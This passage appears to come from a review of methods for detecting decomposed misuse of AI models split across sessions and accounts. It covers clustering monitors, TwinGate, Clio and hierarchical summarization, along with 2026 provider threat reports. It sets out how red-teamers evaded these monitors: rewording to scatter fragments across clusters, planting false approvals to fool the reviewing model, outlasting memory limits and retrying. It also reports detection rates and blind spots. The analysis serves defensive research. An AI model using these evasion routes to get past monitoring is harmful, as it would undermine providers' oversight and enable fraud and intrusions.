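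The paper never defines the 99 in $\text{TTD}_{99}$, the name of the measure. If it means the 99th percentile, both figures describe something close to the worst campaign in the test. The stateful monitor missed 15% of campaigns, and missed campaigns count at their full length, so its figure may just be the length of a long campaign that it never caught. Either way, 25 harmful steps is a lot for an attacker to complete before the first refusal.

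### Two months of attacks on the monitor

The campaigns in the main test did not adapt to the monitor. To see what a determined opponent could do, Brown and colleagues had six red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to improve it) spend two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. The red-teamers made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, and could clear the monitor's memory and start again, which real attackers normally can't do.

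The tasks were ones that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally couldn't, so the red-teamers had a reason to use the monitored model. They found two main weaknesses:

- Superficial changes in wording could lead the embedding model to place related fragments in neighbouring clusters. Each cluster then held only part of the evidence, which delayed the review.
- Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory for too long, where they made later harmless requests look suspicious.

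To address the first weakness, the final version assigns each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. If five fragments fall into two adjacent clusters, a review can now draw on both. To reduce false positives, the software removes duplicates, ranks the remaining requests by suspicion and shows the reviewing model only the top entries. The ranking doesn't account for age, so an old request with a high score can still take up a place. Brown and colleagues don't report how often either weakness remained after these changes, but they acknowledge that an attacker who puts great effort into disguise, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

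Some red-teamers attacked the reviewing model directly by planting false approvals and false monitor results in their requests. The defense caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they tried this, or 82%. The 18% it missed are a concern because any system that reads transcripts from many accounts has to read text that attackers wrote. The defense also caught all 29 sessions in which red-teamers split a task within one conversation. The paper gives no similar totals for distributed attacks, which were the reason for building the monitor.

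To the researchers' surprise, the monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, particularly those that presented an attack as code review or debugging. People developing a jailbreak rarely succeed on the first attempt, so they change it and try again, often under a new user name. These attempts resemble each other and end up in the same clusters, so the reviewing model receives several failed versions alongside the latest one.

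The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related text accumulated in other sessions. This trend is better evidence for keeping memory across sessions than the main results are, because it shows detection improving as that memory fills. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate was higher with 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of history than with fewer than 2,000, but it did not keep rising in longer conversations.

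The conditions were favorable, however, because the red-teamers averaged more than 30 attempts per session and worked on a limited set of tasks, which made their traffic unusually repetitive. An attacker who perfected a jailbreak on another system and used it once would leave no failed versions to find.

### When every exploit exercise counts as misuse

For their tests, Brown and colleagues used a policy that prohibits solving capture-the-flag exploit exercises but allows ordinary software work and defensive security. This let them use realistic tasks without attacking anybody. They say explicitly that they don't recommend refusing such exercises in practice, but the choice of policy still affects how to interpret their results.

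Students and security professionals do these exercises for training. If a university assigns the same exercise to 200 students, the provider receives 200 sessions from separate accounts, each an attempt to exploit the same program. The sessions would form a tight cluster with moderate scores, and the reviewing model would find the same attack steps in many of them. The monitor would probably refuse the students, and each refusal would count as correct under this test's policy, so the published false positive rates don't include one of the groups such a monitor seems most likely to interrupt.

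The harmless traffic is a related weakness because it comes from records of general coding and web tasks, which probably contain little security work. A monitor can therefore do well by recognizing that a group of requests is about security, without checking whether they serve one harmful goal. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the per-account buffer on harder data, where both the harmful and harmless questions concerned dangerous subjects. A comparable test of clustering would mix distributed attacks with traffic from security teams, penetration testers and students, and count refusals of those users as errors.

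The fragments may also be easier to group than those of a real campaign. Each exercise has a small target, often a single program or file, so the subagents' contexts are likely to share distinctive details. An intrusion into a large organization can involve many machines and kinds of work over several weeks.

### What happens as harmless traffic grows

Brown and colleagues write that the stateful monitor's advantage persists but narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. Their published figures don't clearly show whether it narrows. The gain in recall is 6 to 12 percentage points with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one and about 11 points with a hundred, but these comparisons use different false positive rates.

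The stateful monitor's task did become harder as the proportion of harmless conversations grew. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, its best setting caught 87.2% of campaigns and interrupted at most 3.09% of harmless conversations. With a hundred, it had to interrupt 4.30% to catch 85.0%. A stateless monitor doesn't have this problem, because it judges each session separately.

Harmless requests also accumulate in the stateful monitor's clusters. In the earlier example, four scores of just over 0.45 are enough to trigger a review. If one harmless request in 100 scores that high, a cluster of 40 harmless requests has less than a 0.1% chance of containing at least four such requests, but a cluster of 400 has a chance of about 57%. The reviewing model may correctly allow most of these requests, but it has to run far more often, which costs money, delays more users and creates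 more opportunities for error. If the provider raises the threshold from 1.8 to 2.2 to avoid this, the four fragments in the example no longer trigger a review.

Narrower clusters would each collect fewer harmless requests, but a campaign's fragments could more easily scatter across them. The provider could also filter the traffic before clustering it, which Brown and colleagues name as a condition for the method to work well. A filter that kept only requests about security would remove most of the harmless traffic. But the orchestrator in their attack describes each fragment as ordinary engineering work, so the filter might discard the fragments before the monitor could group them.

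## Matching fragments by intent when users are anonymous

Clustering with a general-purpose embedding works when a campaign's fragments resemble each other, but the parts of a plan may have no topic in common. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of somebody building a robot who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in unconnected sessions. A general-purpose embedding would place the battery question near other people's battery questions and far from the builder's motor question.

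The provider may also have no account data it can trust. Some services don't require a login, and an attacker can open accounts that share no payment card or network. The provider then sees a single stream of everyone's requests mixed together. It also can't count on the working model to refuse the fragments. Liao and colleagues had a model split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions, and the eight models they tested answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal.

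TwinGate, a monitor published in April 2026, tries to link fragments under these conditions. It uses only the text of requests to group them by their likely goal.

### Training an encoder to group texts by goal

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding. In contrastive learning, developers label the texts that belong together and show them to the encoder in batches. After each batch, they adjust the encoder's weights so that the embeddings of texts with the same label move closer together and the rest move apart. After enough batches, the distance between embeddings reflects the labels, even when texts with the same label are about different topics. If the labels were authors' names, the encoder would learn to group texts by author.

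TwinGate's developers had several language models split each malicious goal into fragments, then labeled each fragment with its goal, regardless of which model wrote it. They gave the same label to a sentence stating the whole goal. In the relief fund fraud, looking up a charity's registration number has little to do with writing a donation page, but both relate to the sentence "collect donations for a flood fund that doesn't exist". Training pulls each fragment toward this sentence, and two fragments within a distance $a$ of it are at most $2a$ apart. Detection became much worse when the developers left these sentences out of the training data.

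Harmless texts need different treatment, because the people who write them have no common goal. Pulling them together would force recipes, computer code and small talk into the same region and could bring them closer to the malicious texts. The developers therefore use an asymmetric loss. (A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible.) For a malicious text $i$ and another text $p$ with the same goal, the calculation starts with a fraction that compares their closeness with the closeness of $i$ to all the other texts in the batch:

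$$f_{ip} = \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

The loss $L_i$ is the average of $-\log f_{ip}$ over the texts $p$ in the batch that have the same goal as text $i$. The vector $z_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length 1. The product $z_i \cdot z_p$ measures how close two embeddings are and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly training concentrates on the nearest texts.

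Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\tau = 0.1$ and a batch contains a malicious text, another fragment of the same goal, a fragment of a different malicious goal and two harmless texts. At first, the malicious text's closeness is 0.2 to the related fragment, 0.3 to the unrelated fragment and 0.1 to each harmless text. The fraction is then about 0.22 and the loss about 1.5. If training raises the closeness to the related fragment to 0.9 and lowers it to 0.1 for the unrelated fragment and 0 for each harmless text, the loss falls below 0.001.

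The batch loss is the average of $L_i$ over the malicious texts only. A harmless text is never $i$ or $p$, so the loss never pulls it toward other texts. It appears only in the denominator, where it raises the loss if it is close to a malicious text, so training pushes the two apart. Training pushes apart fragments of different malicious goals in the same way.

Detection collapsed when the developers tried a symmetric loss, and it was far worse when they replaced the trained encoder with a larger general-purpose one, so the improvement comes from the training, not the model's size. Liao and colleagues independently found something similar. After contrastive training, their 22-million-parameter encoder was better than much larger general-purpose encoders at finding fragments of the same goal, including goals that were not in its training data.

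### Two encoders and two thresholds

If thousands of people ask for the same birthday message, the trained encoder will place their requests very close together. A monitor that treats closeness as a sign of a shared malicious plan would then refuse them. TwinGate therefore runs a second, frozen encoder, which its developers didn't train further, to compare what the texts literally say.

For each new request $q_t$, the frozen encoder produces a semantic vector $s_t$ and the trained encoder produces an intent vector $z_t$. TwinGate then decides in two stages:

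1. It finds the stored request with the most similar semantic vector. If the similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau_{\text{sem}}$, the new request is nearly a repeat, and TwinGate copies the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, it finds the stored request with the most similar intent vector. If that similarity exceeds a second threshold $\tau_{\text{int}}$, TwinGate refuses the new request. If not, it allows it.

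In both cases, it then stores the two vectors and the decision.

The table shows four requests from four anonymous sessions, again with invented numbers. The semantic threshold is 0.95 and the intent threshold is 0.80.

| Request | Highest semantic similarity | Highest intent similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a named charity's registration number | 0.41 | 0.35 | Allow |
| 2. Suggest a birthday present for a colleague | 0.38 | 0.12 | Allow |
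| 3. Write a donation page with these bank details | 0.55 | 0.86 (with request 1) | Refuse |
| 4. Suggest a birthday gift for somebody at work | 0.97 (with request 2) | Not checked | Allow, as for request 2 |

The first fragment passes because the store contains nothing related to it, unless there is a chance match or somebody else has already asked for part of the same thing. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since one fragment doesn't form a group.

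The intent check covers every stored request, including those that TwinGate allowed, because a second fragment can be caught only by its similarity to a first fragment that passed. But this means a person's request can be refused because it resembles a stranger's request that nobody considered suspicious at the time. Liao and colleagues add a step that might prevent some of these errors. After their encoder retrieves related requests, a guard model checks them together with the new one for harm. TwinGate skips this step to save time.

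Copying earlier decisions can also spread mistakes. If TwinGate wrongly refuses a common question, it will refuse the same question from the next person without checking again.

### What the developers measured

TwinGate's developers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It includes fragments of about 8,600 malicious goals, requests from 250,000 harmless goals and 603,000 unsplit requests. Some of the harmless goals were also split into fragments, so the encoder couldn't succeed just by recognizing the style of a split task. The developers chose the thresholds using separate validation data, then ran TwinGate on test requests in order of arrival.

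TwinGate caught more than 76% of malicious goals while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A goal counts as caught if TwinGate refuses at least one of its fragments. Brown and colleagues used the same lenient rule for campaigns, but the leniency matters more for TwinGate because an anonymous service has no account to ban, and the attacker keeps every answer received before the refusal.

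TwinGate's developers compared it with the sequential monitor by Chen and colleagues, which performs well within one conversation. In a stream that mixed requests from all users, the monitor read a fixed window of recent requests. Its recall was fairly competitive, but it flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, nearly 100 times TwinGate's rate at the same recall.

Even that recall is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that flagged 10% of requests at random would flag at least one fragment in 57% of eight-fragment campaigns. Random flagging at a rate of 0.2% would catch only 1.6% of them, so chance explains almost none of TwinGate's recall. The window is probably the problem. At 1,000 requests a second, even a window of 1,000 requests covers only one second, so two fragments sent a minute apart would never appear in it together.

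TwinGate refuses a request after one sufficiently close match. The developers also tried requiring $k$ matches, on test data that included only one split version of each malicious goal. This test is stricter because fragments from other versions of the same goal can't help detection. For each $k$, they kept false positives below 0.2% of harmless requests.

| Matches required ($k$) | Malicious goals caught | Average position of the first refused fragment | Average number of fragments answered before it |
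|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 | 3.11 |

Raising $k$, the number of matches required, did not improve recall. It might have done so by protecting innocent users, which would permit a looser similarity threshold. A higher $k$ also gives the attacker more answers before TwinGate can react.

The average detection times seem to leave out the missed goals. If every campaign had seven fragments and each missed campaign counted as seven, the averages would be about 2.9 fragments for $k = 1$ and 5.0 for $k = 3$. Both are small compared with the dozens of harmful steps in the distributed agent attacks, but a fragment here is a whole question and its answer, not a single step, and two answers may give someone most of what they need.

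The developers then tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers. This attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defense and 9% of the time with TwinGate. Attackers who knew how the monitor worked and altered their requests to avoid a match succeeded at most 18% of the time.

The 9% figure is surprisingly low for a monitor that misses about 23% of malicious goals. The developers attribute it to the attacker's many failed attempts, which TwinGate stored, giving later attempts more to match. Brown and colleagues saw the same effect when their red-teamers kept revising a jailbreak. An attacker who needs only a few well-prepared requests would give TwinGate less to match, so the 23% is probably a better guide to how many careful campaigns would get through.

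An attacker might also try to fill the store with requests designed to make TwinGate refuse innocent people. When the developers tested this, the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2% however many such requests they added.

### Speed and memory

TwinGate is fast because its encoders are small and it doesn't generate text. The encoders have about 400 million parameters, while the language models in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion. On a server with four graphics processors (GPUs), TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and the other monitors handled around 200 or fewer. It took less than 300 milliseconds for 99% of requests, and it can run while the working model is still reading the prompt, so users may not notice the delay.

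The system keeps the stored vectors in GPU memory. One GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory held vectors for about 6 million requests with almost no effect on speed. At 7 million, memory ran out and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds. At 1,000 requests a second, 6 million requests is 100 minutes of traffic. If the system simply deleted its oldest entries to make room, an attacker who waited two hours between fragments would avoid a match, because the earlier fragment would already be gone.

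TwinGate instead merges similar stored requests into one representative vector when the store is full. A new match refreshes the date on that vector, and TwinGate first removes vectors that have not been matched for a long time. To test this, the developers spaced the fragments of each goal as far apart as possible in the stream, then measured the AUC as they shrank the store. Performance held up when the store had room for 25% of the traffic, but declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%.

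This is a good result for compression, but it doesn't show that TwinGate can keep enough history to detect a slow campaign. The 25% was measured on a test stream of at most 3.62 million requests, the size of the full dataset, which is about an hour of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. If the same ratio held for larger stores, one GPU could cover 24 million requests, or less than seven hours of traffic. A month of traffic would be about 2.6 billion requests, and storing 25% of them would take 108 GPUs. A large provider may be able to afford that, if its retention periods allow it to keep the data that long.

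Accuracy is a bigger worry, because every stored request is another chance for a harmless request to be matched by mistake. Suppose TwinGate flags 0.2% of harmless requests when the store holds a million, and each stored request has the same, independent chance of causing a match. With 6 million stored requests, the false positive rate would rise to 1.2%. With the 648 million needed to cover a month of traffic, it would be about 73%.

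Real traffic wouldn't be this bad, because many requests repeat each other and TwinGate merges similar ones. Still, a provider would probably have to raise the intent threshold as the store grew, which would reduce recall somewhat. The developers measured speed with stores of up to 7 million requests, but they don't report false positive rates at those sizes.

### What the two proofs rule out

The developers give two mathematical arguments that an attacker can't evade TwinGate for long. One is about space. To avoid a refusal, all of a campaign's fragments must have intent vectors at least an angle $r = \arccos(\tau_{\text{int}})$ apart. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, $r$ is about 18 degrees. But the fragments must also serve the same goal, and training has gathered texts with that goal into a region of angular radius $R$. Only a limited number of well-separated points fit in such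 a region:

$$n_{\max} \le \left(\frac{2R}{r}\right)^{d}$$

The exponent $d$ is the number of independent directions in which texts with the same goal can vary. If $2R/r$ is 4, at most 16 fragments fit when $d$ is 2, and at most about a million fit when $d$ is 10.

The bound is therefore useful only if $d$ is very small, and the developers don't report measuring $d$. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, although the texts for one goal may vary in far fewer. Even a limit of 16 fragments wouldn't stop an attacker who uses eight. If the bound is large, the theorem can't rule out a million usable fragments, but it doesn't show that they exist.

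The other argument is about effort. Suppose each earlier fragment rules out a share $\gamma$ of the possible wordings for the next one, independently of the others. The expected number of wordings an attacker must try for fragment $i$ is then at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{i-1}}$$

The number of tries grows exponentially, but campaigns are short. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the eighth fragment takes about 128 tries, which is easy for a program that can test wordings privately. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it takes about 10 million. The developers don't report a value for $\gamma$ either. They do report that more attempts didn't raise the adaptive attackers' success rate, which is much better evidence for TwinGate's robustness than either formula.

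### Harmless requests on sensitive subjects

TwinGate's harmless requests come from general instruction datasets, which are collections of everyday questions and tasks that companies use to train chatbots. These datasets probably contain few questions from penetration testers, toxicologists or fraud investigators, so the false positive rate is weak evidence of how often TwinGate would refuse such questions.

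Such people could be wrongly refused much more often than the average user. Suppose they send 1% of a provider's harmless requests and the monitor refuses 20% of those. If nobody else is wrongly refused, the overall false positive rate is only 0.2%, which sounds excellent. The second encoder wouldn't protect them either. Two toxicologists in different countries may ask related questions that are not near copies of each other. The questions' intent vectors could match while their semantic vectors don't, and TwinGate would refuse whoever asked second.

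Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran TwinGate on traffic that includes this kind of overlap in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The first and last authors, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, also helped develop TwinGate, so the paper is not an independent check, though they had little reason to make their own system look bad. No outside team appears to have reproduced TwinGate's original results.

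The researchers started with 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked directly. Together, the tasks required 365 separate pieces of code. The researchers collected 11,393 matched requests for these pieces, in which someone with an innocent purpose asks for the same code. To count as usable, a monitor could refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones.

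TwinGate's only usable settings, those that met both limits, refused nothing. The settings that met only the first limit refused between 43% and 63% of ordinary requests.

Part of the failure occurred because the software passed only the first 64 tokens of each request to the encoders. The attack fragments had a median length of about 1,300 tokens, and in the harmless requests a shared template took up about half of the 64. The search for similar requests was also approximate, and it found the request nearest to an attack fragment only 17% of the time.

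Sun and colleagues fixed all three faults and tried again. TwinGate's intent score now distinguished attack fragments from ordinary requests fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. But almost every fragment and matched request had a stored neighbor with a similarity of at least 0.999, so there was still no useful threshold. Any threshold low enough to refuse some requests broke one of the limits.

The researchers used the public version of TwinGate without retraining it, and long programming requests are very different from the texts its encoder was trained on, so this result doesn't refute the 76% recall on the original data. But subagents often receive long instructions with a shared template, so TwinGate may also perform poorly on agent traffic.

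The AUC for distinguishing attack fragments from matched requests was 0.50, the same as guessing. Better training can't fix this, because both kinds of request are for the same thing. In the main tests, Sun and colleagues chose at random which of the equivalent requests belonged to the attacker.

### When the text is the same for everyone

In the relief fund example, TwinGate refused the donation page because its intent vector was close to the vector of the earlier registration number lookup. If two unconnected people, like the students on the shared network, had sent requests with the same wording, the vectors would have been the same and TwinGate would have refused the second person. The first case is a fraud because one person receives both answers, which the text of the requests doesn't show.

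Sun and colleagues prove this observation. They describe two situations with identical requests, arriving in the same order and with the same account data. In one, a single person receives all the answers and combines them, while in the other, the answers go to separate people. Any monitor that uses only what the provider sees must act the same way in both, however good its encoder is. Having another model read the requests doesn't help, because whatever it infers comes from the same text.

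They then calculate the best result that any monitor could achieve if it knew exactly what each request was for technically, but not who would combine the answers. The attacker makes one attempt at each fragment, and the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from the innocent ones for the same piece. Let $B$ be the expected number of innocent requests that the monitor refuses. The lowest possible attack success rate, for whichever task is the attacker's best chance, is

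$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

Each task has a piece that the fewest innocent people ask for, and $D$ is the total number of innocent requests for those pieces across all tasks. Refusing everyone who asks for those pieces would stop every attack while turning away the fewest innocent requests. In this dataset, $D$ is 1,998, or 17.5% of the matched requests. A monitor that may refuse only 1% of the matched requests can refuse about 114, so at least 94% of attempts at the attacker's best task would succeed.

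Monitoring works better if innocent users are recognizable. When the innocent users asking for a given piece always came from a known group and the attacker always appeared as a stranger, a monitor could stop every one-attempt attack by refusing newcomers who asked for certain pieces, about 0.8% of matched requests. The advantage disappears if attackers can try again. If the monitor may refuse at most 1% of innocent requests, the attacker's calculated success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

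This seems to contradict TwinGate's own tests, in which more attempts didn't help the attacker. Other traffic probably explains the difference. In TwinGate's tests, few innocent users asked for the same things as the attacker, so failed attempts stood out in the store and made later ones easier to catch. In the newer test, innocent users ask for the same pieces all the time, so a failed attempt looks like another innocent request.

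The key question is therefore how often innocent people make the same requests as attackers, and public data can't answer it. Sun and colleagues varied this rate when they tested ten monitoring policies, including versions of the clustering and sequential monitors. With about 12 matched innocent requests for every attack request, each policy that met both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With only one matched request per attack request, the best policy within the limits let 40% succeed on the first attempt and 84% within five. The language models in these monitors had only 2 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better when overlap is low.

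If attackers can retry without limit, a monitor that can't link their requests can stop them only by refusing everybody at least one piece the attack needs. This requires no memory of earlier requests. It may also block fewer harmless requests than the 17.5% suggests, because that figure is a share of matched requests, not of all traffic. If matched requests made up 0.1% of harmless traffic, the provider would refuse fewer than two harmless requests in 10,000.

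All of those refusals would fall on the few people who need the restricted pieces for honest work. A provider might reasonably accept this for the most dangerous subjects and give those people access once they prove their identity, but they would then lose their anonymity.

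## Reviewing stored traffic after the event

A monitor that runs while the user waits for a reply has little time, and it can compare a new request only with the history it keeps in fast memory. Providers also store past conversations, and a system that reads them later can use slower models and longer histories and pass doubtful cases to human investigators. It can also use information that nobody had at the time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public sources among the places where its investigators get leads, so a server address that a victim reports in June might expose an account that was active in April.

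By the time stored traffic is reviewed, the harm may already have happened. A nightly review would probably find the false relief fund after the appeal had gone out, though perhaps before most of the donations came in. Intrusions can leave even less time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attack in which the intruders went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A daily review would have about a one-in-eight chance of starting during such an attack.

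### How Clio sorts stored conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for, and it also uses the system to look for misuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* how it processes a sample of conversations:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and records its facets, which are attributes such as the language or the task that the user wanted done. Ordinary software works out the simplest facets, such as the number of turns.
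2. An embedding model turns one facet, typically the short description of the task, into an embedding.
3. A clustering program groups the conversations whose embeddings lie close together.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. The same model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that thousands of narrow clusters sit under a few dozen broad headings.
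6. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can color by other facets, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

The third step uses k-means, a standard algorithm that looks for $k$ centroids that make this sum small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert e_i - c_{a(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $c_{a(i)}$ is the centroid of its cluster. The algorithm assigns every conversation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The online monitor for distributed agent attacks had to place each request as it arrived, whereas k-means can move a conversation from Monday to a different cluster because of what arrived on Friday.

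The facet analysts choose determines which conversations count as similar. They can group conversations by topic, for example, or by prompt style. For decomposed misuse, it might help to group them by the organization each request concerns, since fragments with different topics can still have the same target.

Four measures limit what analysts can learn about individuals. Models are instructed to leave out private information both when they describe conversations and when they summarize clusters. For Clio, private information includes details that identify a small business or village. The software discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model then reads the cluster summaries and removes any that still contain private details.

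Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first step. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, but agent sessions are often far longer.

### What the tests of Clio measured

| What Anthropic tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting chats by known topic | 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 ordinary topics | 94% correct (5% by guessing) |
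| Sorting chats by known topic | 19,488 synthetic chats on 18 harmful topics | 84% correct |
| Accuracy of conversation summaries | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged by safety tools | 96% accurate |
| Conversations that didn't clearly belong in their cluster | 5,904 assignments | 3% of a cluster on average |
| Private information | 5,000 real conversations | In about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and no cluster summaries |

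These are good results for a tool that surveys usage, but they don't include recall by campaign or a false positive rate, so we can't tell from them how many coordinated campaigns Clio would miss. When summarizing long conversations about several subjects, the model also sometimes left out some of the user's requests. It typically kept the more harmful ones, which helps with blatant misuse, but it can easily leave out a harmless-looking fragment of decomposed misuse.

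The evidence that Clio finds coordinated accounts comes from three cases. In the first, many accounts asked Claude to generate search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In the second, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, the owners of several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

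Only the keyword case clearly involves harmless conversations that add up to misuse, and even there the accounts all did the same thing. Clio found that repetition, which wouldn't appear in the relief fund's four different sessions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behavior and may miss misuse "encoded subtly across multiple requests to different models".

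Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harms before the 2024 US elections and after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. According to a note on the *Clio* (2024) page, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. That month it reported on a pilot in which outside researchers used the system to study Claude's users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the groups as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR. None of this adds to the evidence on coordinated misuse.

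### Summaries of summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many users. Anthropic developed a second method, hierarchical summarization, to examine one user's activity in depth. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). Their example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating false clicks.

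At the first level, a model summarizes each interaction, which consists of everything Claude received and its reply. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and describes what the user intended and what happened in the real world. At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns the pattern to a harm tier and cites the interactions that support this assessment.

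Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. Together they total 30 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once. If each is summarized in 300 tokens, the second model has to read only 90,000 tokens.

A human reviewer starts with the second-level report. If it seems to indicate a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model chose the citations to support its conclusion. For example, a reviewer would interpret five interactions that look like misuse differently after learning that the other 295 were routine software tests.

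The second level can reveal harms that depend on quantity or combination. Ten thousand clicks on the same advertisement suggest fraud, as do hundreds of near-identical sales listings. The second level could also expose a divided task when one account sent all the fragments, but only if the first summaries kept the details that connect them. In the relief fund example, the summaries might read "looked up a charity" and "wrote a donation page". Both would be accurate, but they would omit the registration number that reveals the fraud. The first model summarizes one interaction at a time, and a single interaction doesn't show which details will matter. Clio's instruction to omit identifying details makes this loss more likely.

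Anthropic's staff checked the first-level summaries against the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. They also calculated precision and recall for the second-level classifications, but Sumers and colleagues don't give the figures, saying only that the second-level summaries were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". Recall would be hard to measure from the review process they describe, since a reviewer who dismisses a harmless-looking report doesn't read the originals.

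The monitor flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which its written instructions hadn't specifically covered. Excluding known testers' activity, the worst behavior it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse in the early months of computer use, or the monitor may have missed some.

Like a per-account buffer, this method is of little use if each account holds only one fragment. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the program, then abandoned the account. A second-level report on any of those accounts would have summarized a single conversation.

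### How investigators joined accounts in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organizations, and Anthropic believes its members were probably based in Changsha, China. As in the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, a lead agent divided work among many subagents. The group also had separate workstreams for intrusions, reconnaissance of foreign governments, malware, and research into weaknesses in security products. The research into security products could pass for legitimate work if seen alone.

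Anthropic treated the streams as one program and noted their shared tools and infrastructure. The group saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. These records probably helped the investigators. A subagent's fresh context may hide a campaign's purpose, but an agent that resumes a campaign has to load some of its history, which the provider can then read.

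The case study doesn't say how many accounts the group used, what first drew Anthropic's attention or how long the operation had been running by then. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a monitor connected the sessions or whether investigators worked outward from one obvious intrusion.

The same report describes several clusters of activity by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates appeared to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. The published evidence for that link is fairly thin, because much cybercrime involves stealing passwords, copying databases and demanding a ransom. This weakness makes little difference to the bans, since each cluster was plainly criminal by itself. But similar approaches and objectives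 would be a poor basis for banning an account whose own conversations looked innocent.

An account's history can also mislead a reviewer. In this case, the attackers stole API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call the model, and used one for about three weeks. During that time, the account's record could mix the customer's requests with the attackers', as in a shared account, and a monitor might suspect the customer. The investigator has to separate the two sets before linking the attackers' requests to the rest of the campaign.

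For covert influence operations, the link between accounts can make the activity objectionable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) concerns two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster wrote comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and asking a chatbot to help express it is harmless.

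OpenAI based its case on the surrounding evidence. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in the voices of various Americans, and had ChatGPT edit reports about building convincing fake personas. Accounts on X that were likely inauthentic then posted the results. Outsiders can examine the screenshots OpenAI published of some posts, but not the prompts. OpenAI also didn't say how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned.

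OpenAI also said the second cluster was likely connected to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI based the link on their behavior on X, where they reposted the cluster's material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Its judgment seems fair, although OpenAI was also the target of the false claims. OpenAI said an overlap in images with an earlier operation was insufficient to establish a connection, and it couldn't determine which institution the operators worked for.

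Attackers sometimes reveal how their separate activities connect. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT like a diary to record a campaign against dissidents. OpenAI's investigators matched the entries with events online, including false rumors in 2023 that a dissident had died. They estimated that the network had hundreds of operators and thousands of fake social media accounts. Much of its content came from other tools, so OpenAI could not have pieced the campaign together from its own traffic without the official's entries.

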